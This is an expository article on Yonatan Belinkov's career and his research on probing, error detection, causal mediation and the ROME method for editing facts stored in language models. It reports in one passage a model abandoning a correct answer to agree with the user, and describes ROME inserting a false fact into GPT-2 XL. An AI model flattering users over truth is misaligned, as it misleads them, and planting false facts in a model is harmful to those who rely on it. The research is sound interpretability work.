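# Yonatan Belinkov: his career and his research on the inner workings of language models

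## From Arabic studies to a Technion professorship

Yonatan Belinkov is a computer scientist at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa. He studies the internal mechanisms of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and develops methods for changing them. The work matters because these programs run on billions of numbers set by training rather than on rules written line by line, so when a model gives a false answer or leaks a phone number, its developer has no obvious place to look for the cause. In 2025 the Wolf Foundation, an Israeli body that awards prizes in science and the arts, honoured him for explaining the internal mechanisms of AI systems and finding ways to intervene in their computations.

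A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. It turns each word into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that outputs one number. The full list a layer computes for a word or a sentence is called its representation. Most of these numbers have no obvious meaning to a person. Interpretability research examines these internal workings to explain the network's behaviour.

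### Tel Aviv and MIT

According to his Technion page, Belinkov earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and Arabic studies at Tel Aviv University, and then a master's in Arabic studies there. His master's thesis described the Arabic dialect of Jisr az-Zarqa, an Arab town on Israel's Mediterranean coast. During his master's, he also worked as a software engineer at the company IntuView.

He then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he joined the Spoken Language Systems group in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and did his doctorate under James Glass. He received his PhD in electrical engineering and computer science in 2018, according to the speaker biography in Harvard SEAS's *AI Interpretability*. His thesis analysed the representations inside neural networks for machine translation and speech recognition.

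During the same years he tested how easily translation networks break. He wrote *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) with Yonatan Bisk, then at the University of Washington. They contributed equally, decided the order of their names with a bartender's coin, and presented the paper in 2018 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper starts from an internet joke, a paragraph that people can read even though the inner letters of its words are scrambled. Google Translate produced gibberish when given a scrambled German version, but a native German speaker who had never seen the joke translated it without difficulty.

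All three research systems in their experiments had some access to the spelling within words. One reads and writes single characters, and another, the widely used toolkit Nematus, splits words into fragments. The third, which they trained and called charCNN, builds its representation of each word from its letters. Such designs help with words a system has not seen before and with languages in which one word takes many forms. Belinkov already knew this from his work with Glass on translation between Arabic and Hebrew, published in 2016.

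Belinkov and Bisk added errors to French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks and had the systems translate them into English. To create artificial errors, they swapped two neighbouring letters inside each word of four letters or more, shuffled letters at random, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' writing, and substituted one wherever their list had an entry for the word. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a machine's wording overlaps with a human translator's.

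On German, Nematus's score fell sharply, from 34.22 to 3.39 after a single letter swap in each longer word, and to 10.68 with human misspellings. Human errors also lowered Google Translate's German score from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting every correction from Google's own spell checker before translating raised it only to 25.0. On Czech, the spell checker slightly lowered the score.

These tests are harsh, because most people don't make a swap in every longer word they type, and the human misspellings replaced about 40% of the words in the German test set. Still, quality dropped substantially even when Belinkov and Bisk corrupted only a small share of the words.

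Their remedy was to put errors into the training data. The scores below are for charCNN translating German into English.

| Training text | Clean test | Letter swaps | Fully scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Fully scrambled words | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Human errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
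| Mix of scrambling, typos and human errors | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

A network trained on one kind of error handles that kind and hardly any other. Training on the mixture gives decent results on all of them but lowers the score on clean text by about 3.5 points. The score on human errors is probably somewhat inflated, because the misspellings in the training and test sets came from the same list, and the authors acknowledge that some replacements appear in both.

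No network that trained only on artificial errors did well on human ones. To see why, Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German misspellings and found that roughly a third were phonetic and another third left letters out. Their artificial errors imitated neither kind. However, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported that training on a different mix of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the quality lost to human misspellings, while scores on clean text changed by less than one point. On MTNT, a separate benchmark of noisy text, the same training made no significant difference.

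### Harvard

After his doctorate, Belinkov was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences and continued to work with the MIT group. The Israel Young Academy lists him as a Mind Brain Behavior postdoctoral fellow during this time. The fellowship is named after a Harvard initiative that brings together researchers on those subjects from across the university.

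On his own page, Belinkov says he worked mainly with Stuart Shieber at Harvard. He does not mention Alexander Rush, another Harvard computer scientist at the time, but Rush co-authored one of the best-known papers from those years, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019). Belinkov and Adam Poliak of Johns Hopkins University contributed equally to the paper, and their co-authors were Shieber, Benjamin Van Durme and Rush. The paper shows that Rush collaborated with Belinkov during the Harvard period, but not that he supervised him. The Mind, Brain, and Behavior Initiative supported Belinkov's share of the work, according to the acknowledgements.

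The paper deals with natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding. The system receives a premise, such as "a woman is talking on the phone", and a hypothesis, such as "a woman is sleeping", and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses in the large collections of such pairs, and they fell into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for which a worker who needed a contradiction wrote that she is *not* taking money for any of them. Negation words became a sign of contradiction, and a classifier that never saw the premise could label a large share of the test pairs correctly. A high score may therefore reflect the workers' habits more than an understanding of how the two sentences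 relate.

Belinkov and his co-authors proposed to turn the training task around. Usually a network learns the probability of the label y given the premise P and the hypothesis H. They asked instead for the probability of the premise given the hypothesis and the label, a task that nobody can solve by looking at the hypothesis alone. Computing that probability over all possible sentences is out of the question, but Bayes' rule rewrites it in manageable terms:

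log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

If premises and hypotheses are paired at random when the label is unknown, the middle term is constant and drops out. This leaves the ordinary training objective minus a penalty that grows with how well the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

To estimate the penalty, the authors added a small classifier that receives only the representation of the hypothesis and learns to predict the label from it. The part of the network that produces this representation gets the opposite training signal, so it learns to make the prediction harder. They also tried a version without the classifier, pairing some hypotheses with random premises and training the network not to get the label right on those pairs.

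A toy experiment shows the effect. The task was to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, and in the training data every correct pair also contained an extra letter c. An ordinary network learned to look for the c and did no better than chance on test data without it. A network trained with a strong enough penalty reached 100% accuracy.

The benefit on real text was modest. Belinkov and his co-authors trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, which is known for its artifacts, and tested on 12 other datasets. The hypothesis-only classifier improved on the ordinary network in 9 of the 12. Eight of those gains were below two percentage points, and the largest was 6.5. Accuracy on the Stanford test itself fell by 1.1 points on average, roughly as expected when a network gives up a shortcut that works there. The variant with random premises produced some much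 bigger gains, including 31 points on one dataset, but it beat the ordinary network on only 5 datasets and lowered accuracy on the Stanford test by 11 points on average. The researchers chose settings separately for each target dataset, using a held-out part of it, so the results assume that some labelled data from the new source is available.

They were cautious about what they had removed, noting that a poorly trained classifier may fail to find a bias that is still in the representation.

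### Haifa

Belinkov joined the Technion's Taub Faculty of Computer Science in October 2020. A few months earlier, the faculty had congratulated him on an award for academic excellence from the Azrieli Foundation, which supports researchers in Israel (Technion, *Azrieli Scholarship to Dr. Yonatan Belinkov*, 2020). He held the foundation's Early Career Faculty fellowship in 2020–2021.

His next large source of funding was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker worried about the long-term risks of AI. It had called for projects on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In January 2023, Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* announced that he and David Bau of Northeastern University had won funding for an "Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence". The grant was for methods that trace the knowledge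 inside large language models and help control abilities that emerge unexpectedly.

The size of his share is not public. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives a total of $16,604,737 for 24 named recipients, including Belinkov. An earlier version from Open Philanthropy, with the same title and year, gives a total of $14,459,002 and does not include him. Both versions give the award date as April 2022, so he was probably added to that round later.

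In September 2024 he won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which pays for early-career scientists to build up a research group. The Technion reported a success rate of 11% that year, with €780 million for 494 grants. That works out at about €1.6 million each on average, though individual grants differ. His project is called Control-LM, and CORDIS's *Interpreting and controlling large language models*, the entry in the European Union's research database, sets out four objectives:

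- to find out how language models store and recall information, and to develop ways of updating and repairing it
- to explain the mechanisms behind higher-level abilities such as reasoning, and to repair problems that alignment training causes
- to study how the training process shapes these mechanisms, and to control training more finely
- to establish a standard benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out the computations inside a network.

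Unlike the others, the last of these is a service to other researchers. Groups in the field have tended to test their methods on different models and tasks, which makes it hard to tell which method works better.

Belinkov won the Krill Prize in 2025. The Wolf Foundation gives it each year to researchers recently recruited by Israeli universities who have already distinguished themselves. He was one of ten winners, according to the Technion, and the ceremony took place on 4 June.

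He is now an associate professor, but sources disagree about his rank because it changed at about this time. In a notice of May 2025, the Technion (2025) still listed him as a senior lecturer, the Israeli grade that English-language pages usually give as assistant professor. His promotion to associate professor appears in the Azrieli Foundation's *Fellows' Appointment, Promotions, and Achievements* (2026), dated 3 March 2026. The Harvard speaker page uses both titles, "assistant" beside his name and "associate" in the biography below it.

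He returned to Harvard for the 2025–2026 academic year as a visiting scholar at the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. Lang (2025), in *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*, quotes him as wanting to scale up interpretability to "more realistic use cases" and to work with people who study the brain. His group is still interested in Hebrew and Arabic, but by then it had also begun studying models that combine language and images, and models trained on protein sequences, which he studies with the biologist Tal Pupko of Tel Aviv University.

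During that year he also became one of seven new members of the Israel Young Academy, which the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities initiated in 2012. The Technion says the academy works to strengthen the ties between science, public policy and Israeli society, and looks for members who show public commitment as well as do good research. The faculty announced his election on 18 May 2026 in Technion's *Warm Congratulations to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov on His Election as a Member* (2026).

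Belinkov's Kempner appointment was for one academic year and has ended. On his home page, *Yonatan Belinkov*, he invited students seeking a master's or doctoral adviser for 2026–2027 to write to his Technion address, which suggests that he planned to be back in Haifa by autumn 2026.

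## Probing: reading a model's knowledge from its representations

Belinkov's doctoral thesis, *On internal language representations in deep learning* (2018), deals with a difficulty that came with neural networks. Older translation programs often had a separate part for grammar, which their developers could inspect. A neural network learns the whole task from examples, such as sentences paired with their translations, and nobody tells it what a noun or a plural is. Belinkov investigated whether networks pick up such things anyway, and in which layers. His method has three steps:

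1. Train a network on a large task such as translation.
2. Freeze the network, so that nothing in it changes any more, run sentences through it and record the representation of each word at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict a simple property of the word, such as its part of speech, from that representation alone.

If the classifier does well on sentences outside its training data, the representations must hold information about the property. Researchers call such a classifier a probing classifier, or probe.

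### Word structure in translation networks

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) used the method to study morphology, the internal structure of words. Arabic is a good test case because one written word often corresponds to several English words. For instance, "the" is a prefix, "Al-", attached to the noun.

Belinkov and his colleagues trained networks on TED talks to translate Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and Arabic into Hebrew and German. Each network has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into representations, and a decoder, which produces the translation from them. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer.

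Some of the encoders were word-based and gave every word in the vocabulary its own list of numbers, so the Arabic for "book" and "the book" started out as unrelated items. Others were character-based and built the list from the word's letters. The table shows how often the probe predicted the right part of speech, in percent. Gold tags come from annotated reference collections, which the authors had only for Arabic and German, and automatic tags come from existing tagging software.

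| Translation | Gold tags, word-based | Gold tags, character-based | Automatic tags, word-based | Automatic tags, character-based | BLEU, word-based | BLEU, character-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English | 80.31 | 93.66 | 89.62 | 95.35 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Arabic–Hebrew | 78.20 | 92.48 | 88.33 | 94.66 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| German–English | 87.68 | 94.57 | 93.54 | 94.63 | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| French–English | – | – | 94.61 | 95.55 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
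| Czech–English | – | – | 75.71 | 79.10 | 23.2 | 25.4 |

The definite article, the prefix "Al-", accounts for part of the difference in Arabic. The probe often mistook a noun with the article for one without it when it used word-based representations, but hardly ever when it used character-based ones. The gain was largest for rare words, because common words appear often enough in training for a word-based network to learn them without their spelling. In the Arabic–Hebrew system, character-based representations raised accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall and by 37.6 points on words missing from the training data.

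Belinkov and colleagues also compared the encoder's two layers. The first gave better part-of-speech predictions than the second for every language pair, but adding the second layer improved translation, by 1.11 BLEU points for the word-based Arabic–Hebrew system. They suggested that lower layers mainly capture word structure and higher ones meaning. The claim about higher layers is a conjecture, since they did not probe for meaning in this study.

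More surprisingly, networks trained to translate the same Arabic sentences into different languages learned the best representations of Arabic words when the target was English, followed by German and then Hebrew. Hebrew might have been expected to teach a network more about Arabic word structure than English, since its morphology is similarly rich. To test whether the English system did better simply because it translated better, the authors trained a network to reproduce its Arabic input. It did so almost perfectly, but its representations were worse for predicting parts of speech, so a high BLEU score alone does not guarantee good representations.

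The version of the paper now online has new results and a new discussion in section 5, which covers the decoder. In the revised figures, the probe does almost as well on Arabic words with the decoder's representations (86.71%) as with the encoder's (89.62%). The authors had suspected that attention, the mechanism that links each output word to the relevant source words, makes the decoder's representations worse. Removing attention lowered the decoder's figure slightly, to 85.54%, and the encoder's much more, to 74.10%.

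In his thesis, Belinkov applied the same three steps to speech recognition networks to find out how they encode speech sounds. In 2019 he and Glass published a survey of methods for analysing neural networks that process language. He has also helped organise BlackboxNLP, a workshop series on the subject.

### His critique of the method

By 2021, many groups were using probes, but they drew different conclusions from a good score. Some took it as a sign of high-quality representations, and others as evidence of how the network performs its task. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) examined which of these conclusions are justified.

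He starts by defining the original model f, which maps an input x to an output y, for example a film review to the label "positive". The model's representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, such as the part of speech of each word. The probe's accuracy depends on f, g, the dataset used to train the model, and the dataset used to train the probe.

If the probe scores 87.8%, researchers need something to compare it with to judge whether that is high. Always guessing the most common answer gives a lower bound. A stricter baseline is a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Such probes do surprisingly well because even random features preserve a lot of information about the input. For an upper bound, researchers can use human performance or a model built specifically to predict z.

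Even a score far above the baselines may be due to the probe. A large enough probe can memorise which label goes with which word, and then it needs the representation only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No linguistic knowledge helps with such a control task, so a probe can do well on it only by memorising. They then defined

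selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a simple probe labels 94% of words correctly on the real task and 60% on the control task, so its selectivity is 34 points. A larger probe scores 95% and 90%, for a selectivity of 5 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 95% accuracy is weak evidence about the representations.

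Hewitt and Liang got similar results on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the linguistic task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not improve selectivity.

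This affects Belinkov's own 2017 work, in which the probe typically had 500 hidden units and used dropout. Memorisation can hardly explain the gain on words absent from the training data. The comparison of layers is less secure. In ELMo, the first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher simply because it makes the word easier to identify. The same could be true of the translation networks, although Belinkov and his co-authors saw similar trends with a linear probe.

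Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Researchers still use them, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where the control labels depend on a state's position in a chain of reasoning because a probe could score well just by recognising that position.

Researchers also disagree about how large a probe should be. Some prefer linear probes, arguing that these find only information that is easy to extract. Others argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the representations contain. A compromise is to report a probe's accuracy together with its complexity.

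None of these controls shows whether the model uses the property to make its predictions. Researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, so a good score shows only that the representation correlates with the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, the premise-and-hypothesis task from Belinkov's Harvard years. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the pairs apart. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed both for tense.

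The probe scored 82.79% on the first network and 82.93% on the second, with chance at 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that both networks started with. When the researchers began with random vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and almost equal.

They also returned to the toy task from Belinkov's earlier work on inference, deciding whether two strings begin with the same letter. This time they inserted an extra c into half the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could tell from the representations whether a string contained one, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. The experiments used older designs rather than transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but they are enough to show that a model does not necessarily use the information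 a probe can read from its representations.

A probe may rely on features unrelated to the property it was trained to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The standard training method places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If an unrelated feature happens to match the concept in those examples, using it increases this distance, so the probe uses it.

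Belinkov concluded that absolute claims about the quality of representations are hard to justify. Relative claims, such as those about how easily a probe can extract a property, are possible with good controls. Finding out which properties a model uses requires intervening in its representations. He also found few cases where probing had led to a better model. One was his own speech work with Glass, which partly motivated other researchers to train the middle layers of a recogniser on speech sounds.

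### Detecting a model's errors

Probes came back into wide use with large language models, but researchers now wanted to know whether an answer was true. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, a paper from Belinkov's group published at ICLR 2025, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They tested two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets and did not restrict the length of the answers.

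Their main discovery was where to place the probe. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and earlier probes usually read the last token of the answer or of the question. But in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and her co-authors used a language model to find these exact answer tokens and probed them instead.

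They measured success with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table compares probes with the best of six methods that use the model's output probabilities. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, and Winobias tests for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns.

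| Model and dataset | Best output-based method | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, maths | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, maths | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

In these tests, the researchers had trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question. They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, and found little evidence of a general signal of truth. Most scores were still above 0.5, but the researchers had counted reversed signals as successes, and the probes scored little better than the best output-based method. Probes carried over mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another. Orgad and colleagues concluded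 that models encode several distinct notions of truth, and they advised caution in using such detectors in practice.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) are somewhat more hopeful in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as logical, fictional or ethical, worked well on the other four. They failed almost completely, scoring about 0.55, when the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a shared signal exists, but a probe trained on one kind of example may miss it. The model may not use this signal. Pushing the representations along a shared direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, whereas pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved it.

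It is also unclear whether these probes detect anything specific to the model, since some questions are hard for every model and a probe may just recognise those. Belinkov helped test this in *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, once from its own representation of the question and once from another model's. On the full test sets, the other model's representations generally worked just as well. However, models are right or wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for maths, and this overlap could hide a difference.

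The researchers therefore looked only at the questions on which two models disagreed. On factual questions, a model's own representations had a small advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score. They had no advantage on maths questions. These probes were given only the question, so the result does not rule out a stronger private signal in the answer tokens that Orgad and her co-authors used.

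*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes detectors that run a finished answer through a separate, open model and probe that model instead of the one that wrote the answer. This may be convenient in practice, since companies rarely open up their models. The detectors reached an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894 on a test of whether answers stick to their source texts, in which about 35% of the answers contained errors. For two models with an error rate near 10%, the detectors' F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, dropped to about 0.40. A detector's decision threshold may therefore need resetting for each new model.

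### Hidden factual knowledge

Orgad and her co-authors had also used the probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. This raised accuracy most where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, by 30 to 40 points for some types of error. The result suggested that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, with Belinkov and Orgad among the authors, turned the suggestion into something measurable. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, give each a score, and define knowledge as

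K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

The scores can be external, computed only from the model's output probabilities, or internal, computed by a probe on its representations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is confusing because BMW makes an engine called B58. For Gemma 2 9B, the candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. When the researchers ranked the answers by how likely the model was to generate them, the correct answer ranked higher in 3 of the 8 pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked by the probability of "True", it ranked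 higher in 5. With the probe, it ranked higher in all 8, although the model had not produced "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Averaged over three models, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 tries.

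Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, so the main difficulty is getting the model to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because the method requires a lot of computation. According to *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), later work by Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models are also limited by recall rather than by what they encode.

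Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, dispute how much of this knowledge is hidden. They asked a very small model whether conclusions followed from premises, and it answered "yes" all 1,200 times. A probe on its representations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.89. The scores were biased towards "yes", and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008.

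That explanation does not carry over directly to *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the answers to a question, and shifting all the scores by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write their own answers, as they do in most studies of this kind, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data. Gekhman and his co-authors compared their probe mainly with output probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the 40% one could recover from the text of the answers alone, or with a probe on a different model.

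## Intervening in the model: gender bias and stored facts

Probes cannot show which properties a model uses, so researchers also need interventions, in which they change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output. Belinkov began using interventions at Harvard, in a study of gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The study appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 as *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. A longer version, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), extended the analysis to other models. Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann and Belinkov contributed equally.

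### Measuring a component's share

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. A drug might give some patients a headache, for example, and the aspirin they take for it might also affect their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and an internal component, such as a neuron, corresponds to the aspirin.

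Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word. The researchers measured bias as

y = p(he) ÷ p(she)

In their example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to about 13.1. They defined three effects, each as a proportion of the original y:

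- The total effect is the change in y when "nurse" becomes "man". Here it is 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
- The direct effect is the change when "nurse" becomes "man" but one component keeps the value it had for "nurse".
- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt keeps "nurse" but one component gets the value it would have for "man".

The indirect effect measures how much of the effect passes through a component. If changing one neuron's value makes "he" much more likely, information about gender passes through that neuron. A researcher can run a model twice on the same sentence with a single number changed, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

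The total effect measures more than prejudice, though. A model with no preference between "he" and "she" for nurses would have a y of 1, but its total effect in this example would still be about 12, because "he" is the correct pronoun for "man".

### Where GPT-2 carried the bias

To test neurons, the researchers combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. They tested attention heads, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words, with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", and swapped "she" for "he".

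The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. Changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the first layer or in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent words. A small group can match the whole network partly because many of the other components reduce the effect.

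The heads worked almost independently, so their separate effects added up to roughly their joint effect. But the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when the researchers changed all the neurons at once, so testing neurons one at a time would miss most of their joint effect.

Two other language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few influential heads. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, the result depended on how the researchers scored the continuations. The concentration of influential neurons at the start of the network did not hold consistently in models outside the GPT-2 family. The researchers located the bias but did not try to remove it.

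### Tracing a fact

Belinkov then turned from bias to facts, working with David Bau on research partly funded by their joint Open Philanthropy grant. Bau had previously switched individual neurons on and off in image-generating networks, and had found a way to rewrite single associations in them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used mediation analysis to look for the place where GPT-2 XL stores a fact, and then tried to change the fact there. Kevin Meng of MIT and Bau contributed equally, and Belinkov is the last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher.

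Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one state from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

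The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. The largest recovery from restoring a single state was 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48 and the last token of the subject's name. States near the end of the network and the end of the prompt also mattered, which the authors expected because the model makes its prediction there.

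Each layer of a transformer contains an attention part and an MLP layer, which processes each word position separately through many neurons. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers repeated the tracing with the MLP outputs frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so the effect of those states depends on the MLP layers above them.

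Meng and his co-authors concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a subject's name and output what the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Changing a fact

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix, W, in one MLP layer. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers representing the subject, and multiplying it by W gives a value that represents the subject's properties. In one test, they used ROME to insert the false statement that the physicist Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine.

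1. *Find the key.* Run Curie's name through the model after a variety of short random texts, and average the numbers that enter W at the last token of the name. This gives the key k\*.
2. *Find the value.* Search for an output v\* that makes the model complete the statement with "medicine", while changing its predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" as little as possible. The weights stay the same during this step.
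3. *Insert the pair.* Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* and disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes how keys are usually distributed, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k\*. The update is called "rank one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

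Before the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie worked with his wife on radiation research. Afterwards it named Joseph Lister, a fellow physician, as his collaborator and credited Curie with the first vaccine. It still made its earlier mistake of placing Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy. MEND, a rival editing method, also changed Millikan's field to medicine. Even a successful edit risks leading the model to add details that nobody supplied and that are probably false, such as the vaccine claim.

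For a larger test, the authors built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, and used 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. The scores below are percentages. The first two are how often the new answer became more probable than the true one, first with the original wording and then with paraphrases. The third is how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects, whose answers should not change. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

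| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME was the only method that did well on both paraphrases and similar subjects. But the test was lenient, since the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, even if the model would not actually write it. Fifteen volunteers compared texts and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent than those from limited fine-tuning. An edit also works in only one direction, so after changing the Space Needle's location, the statement "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" would need a separate edit.

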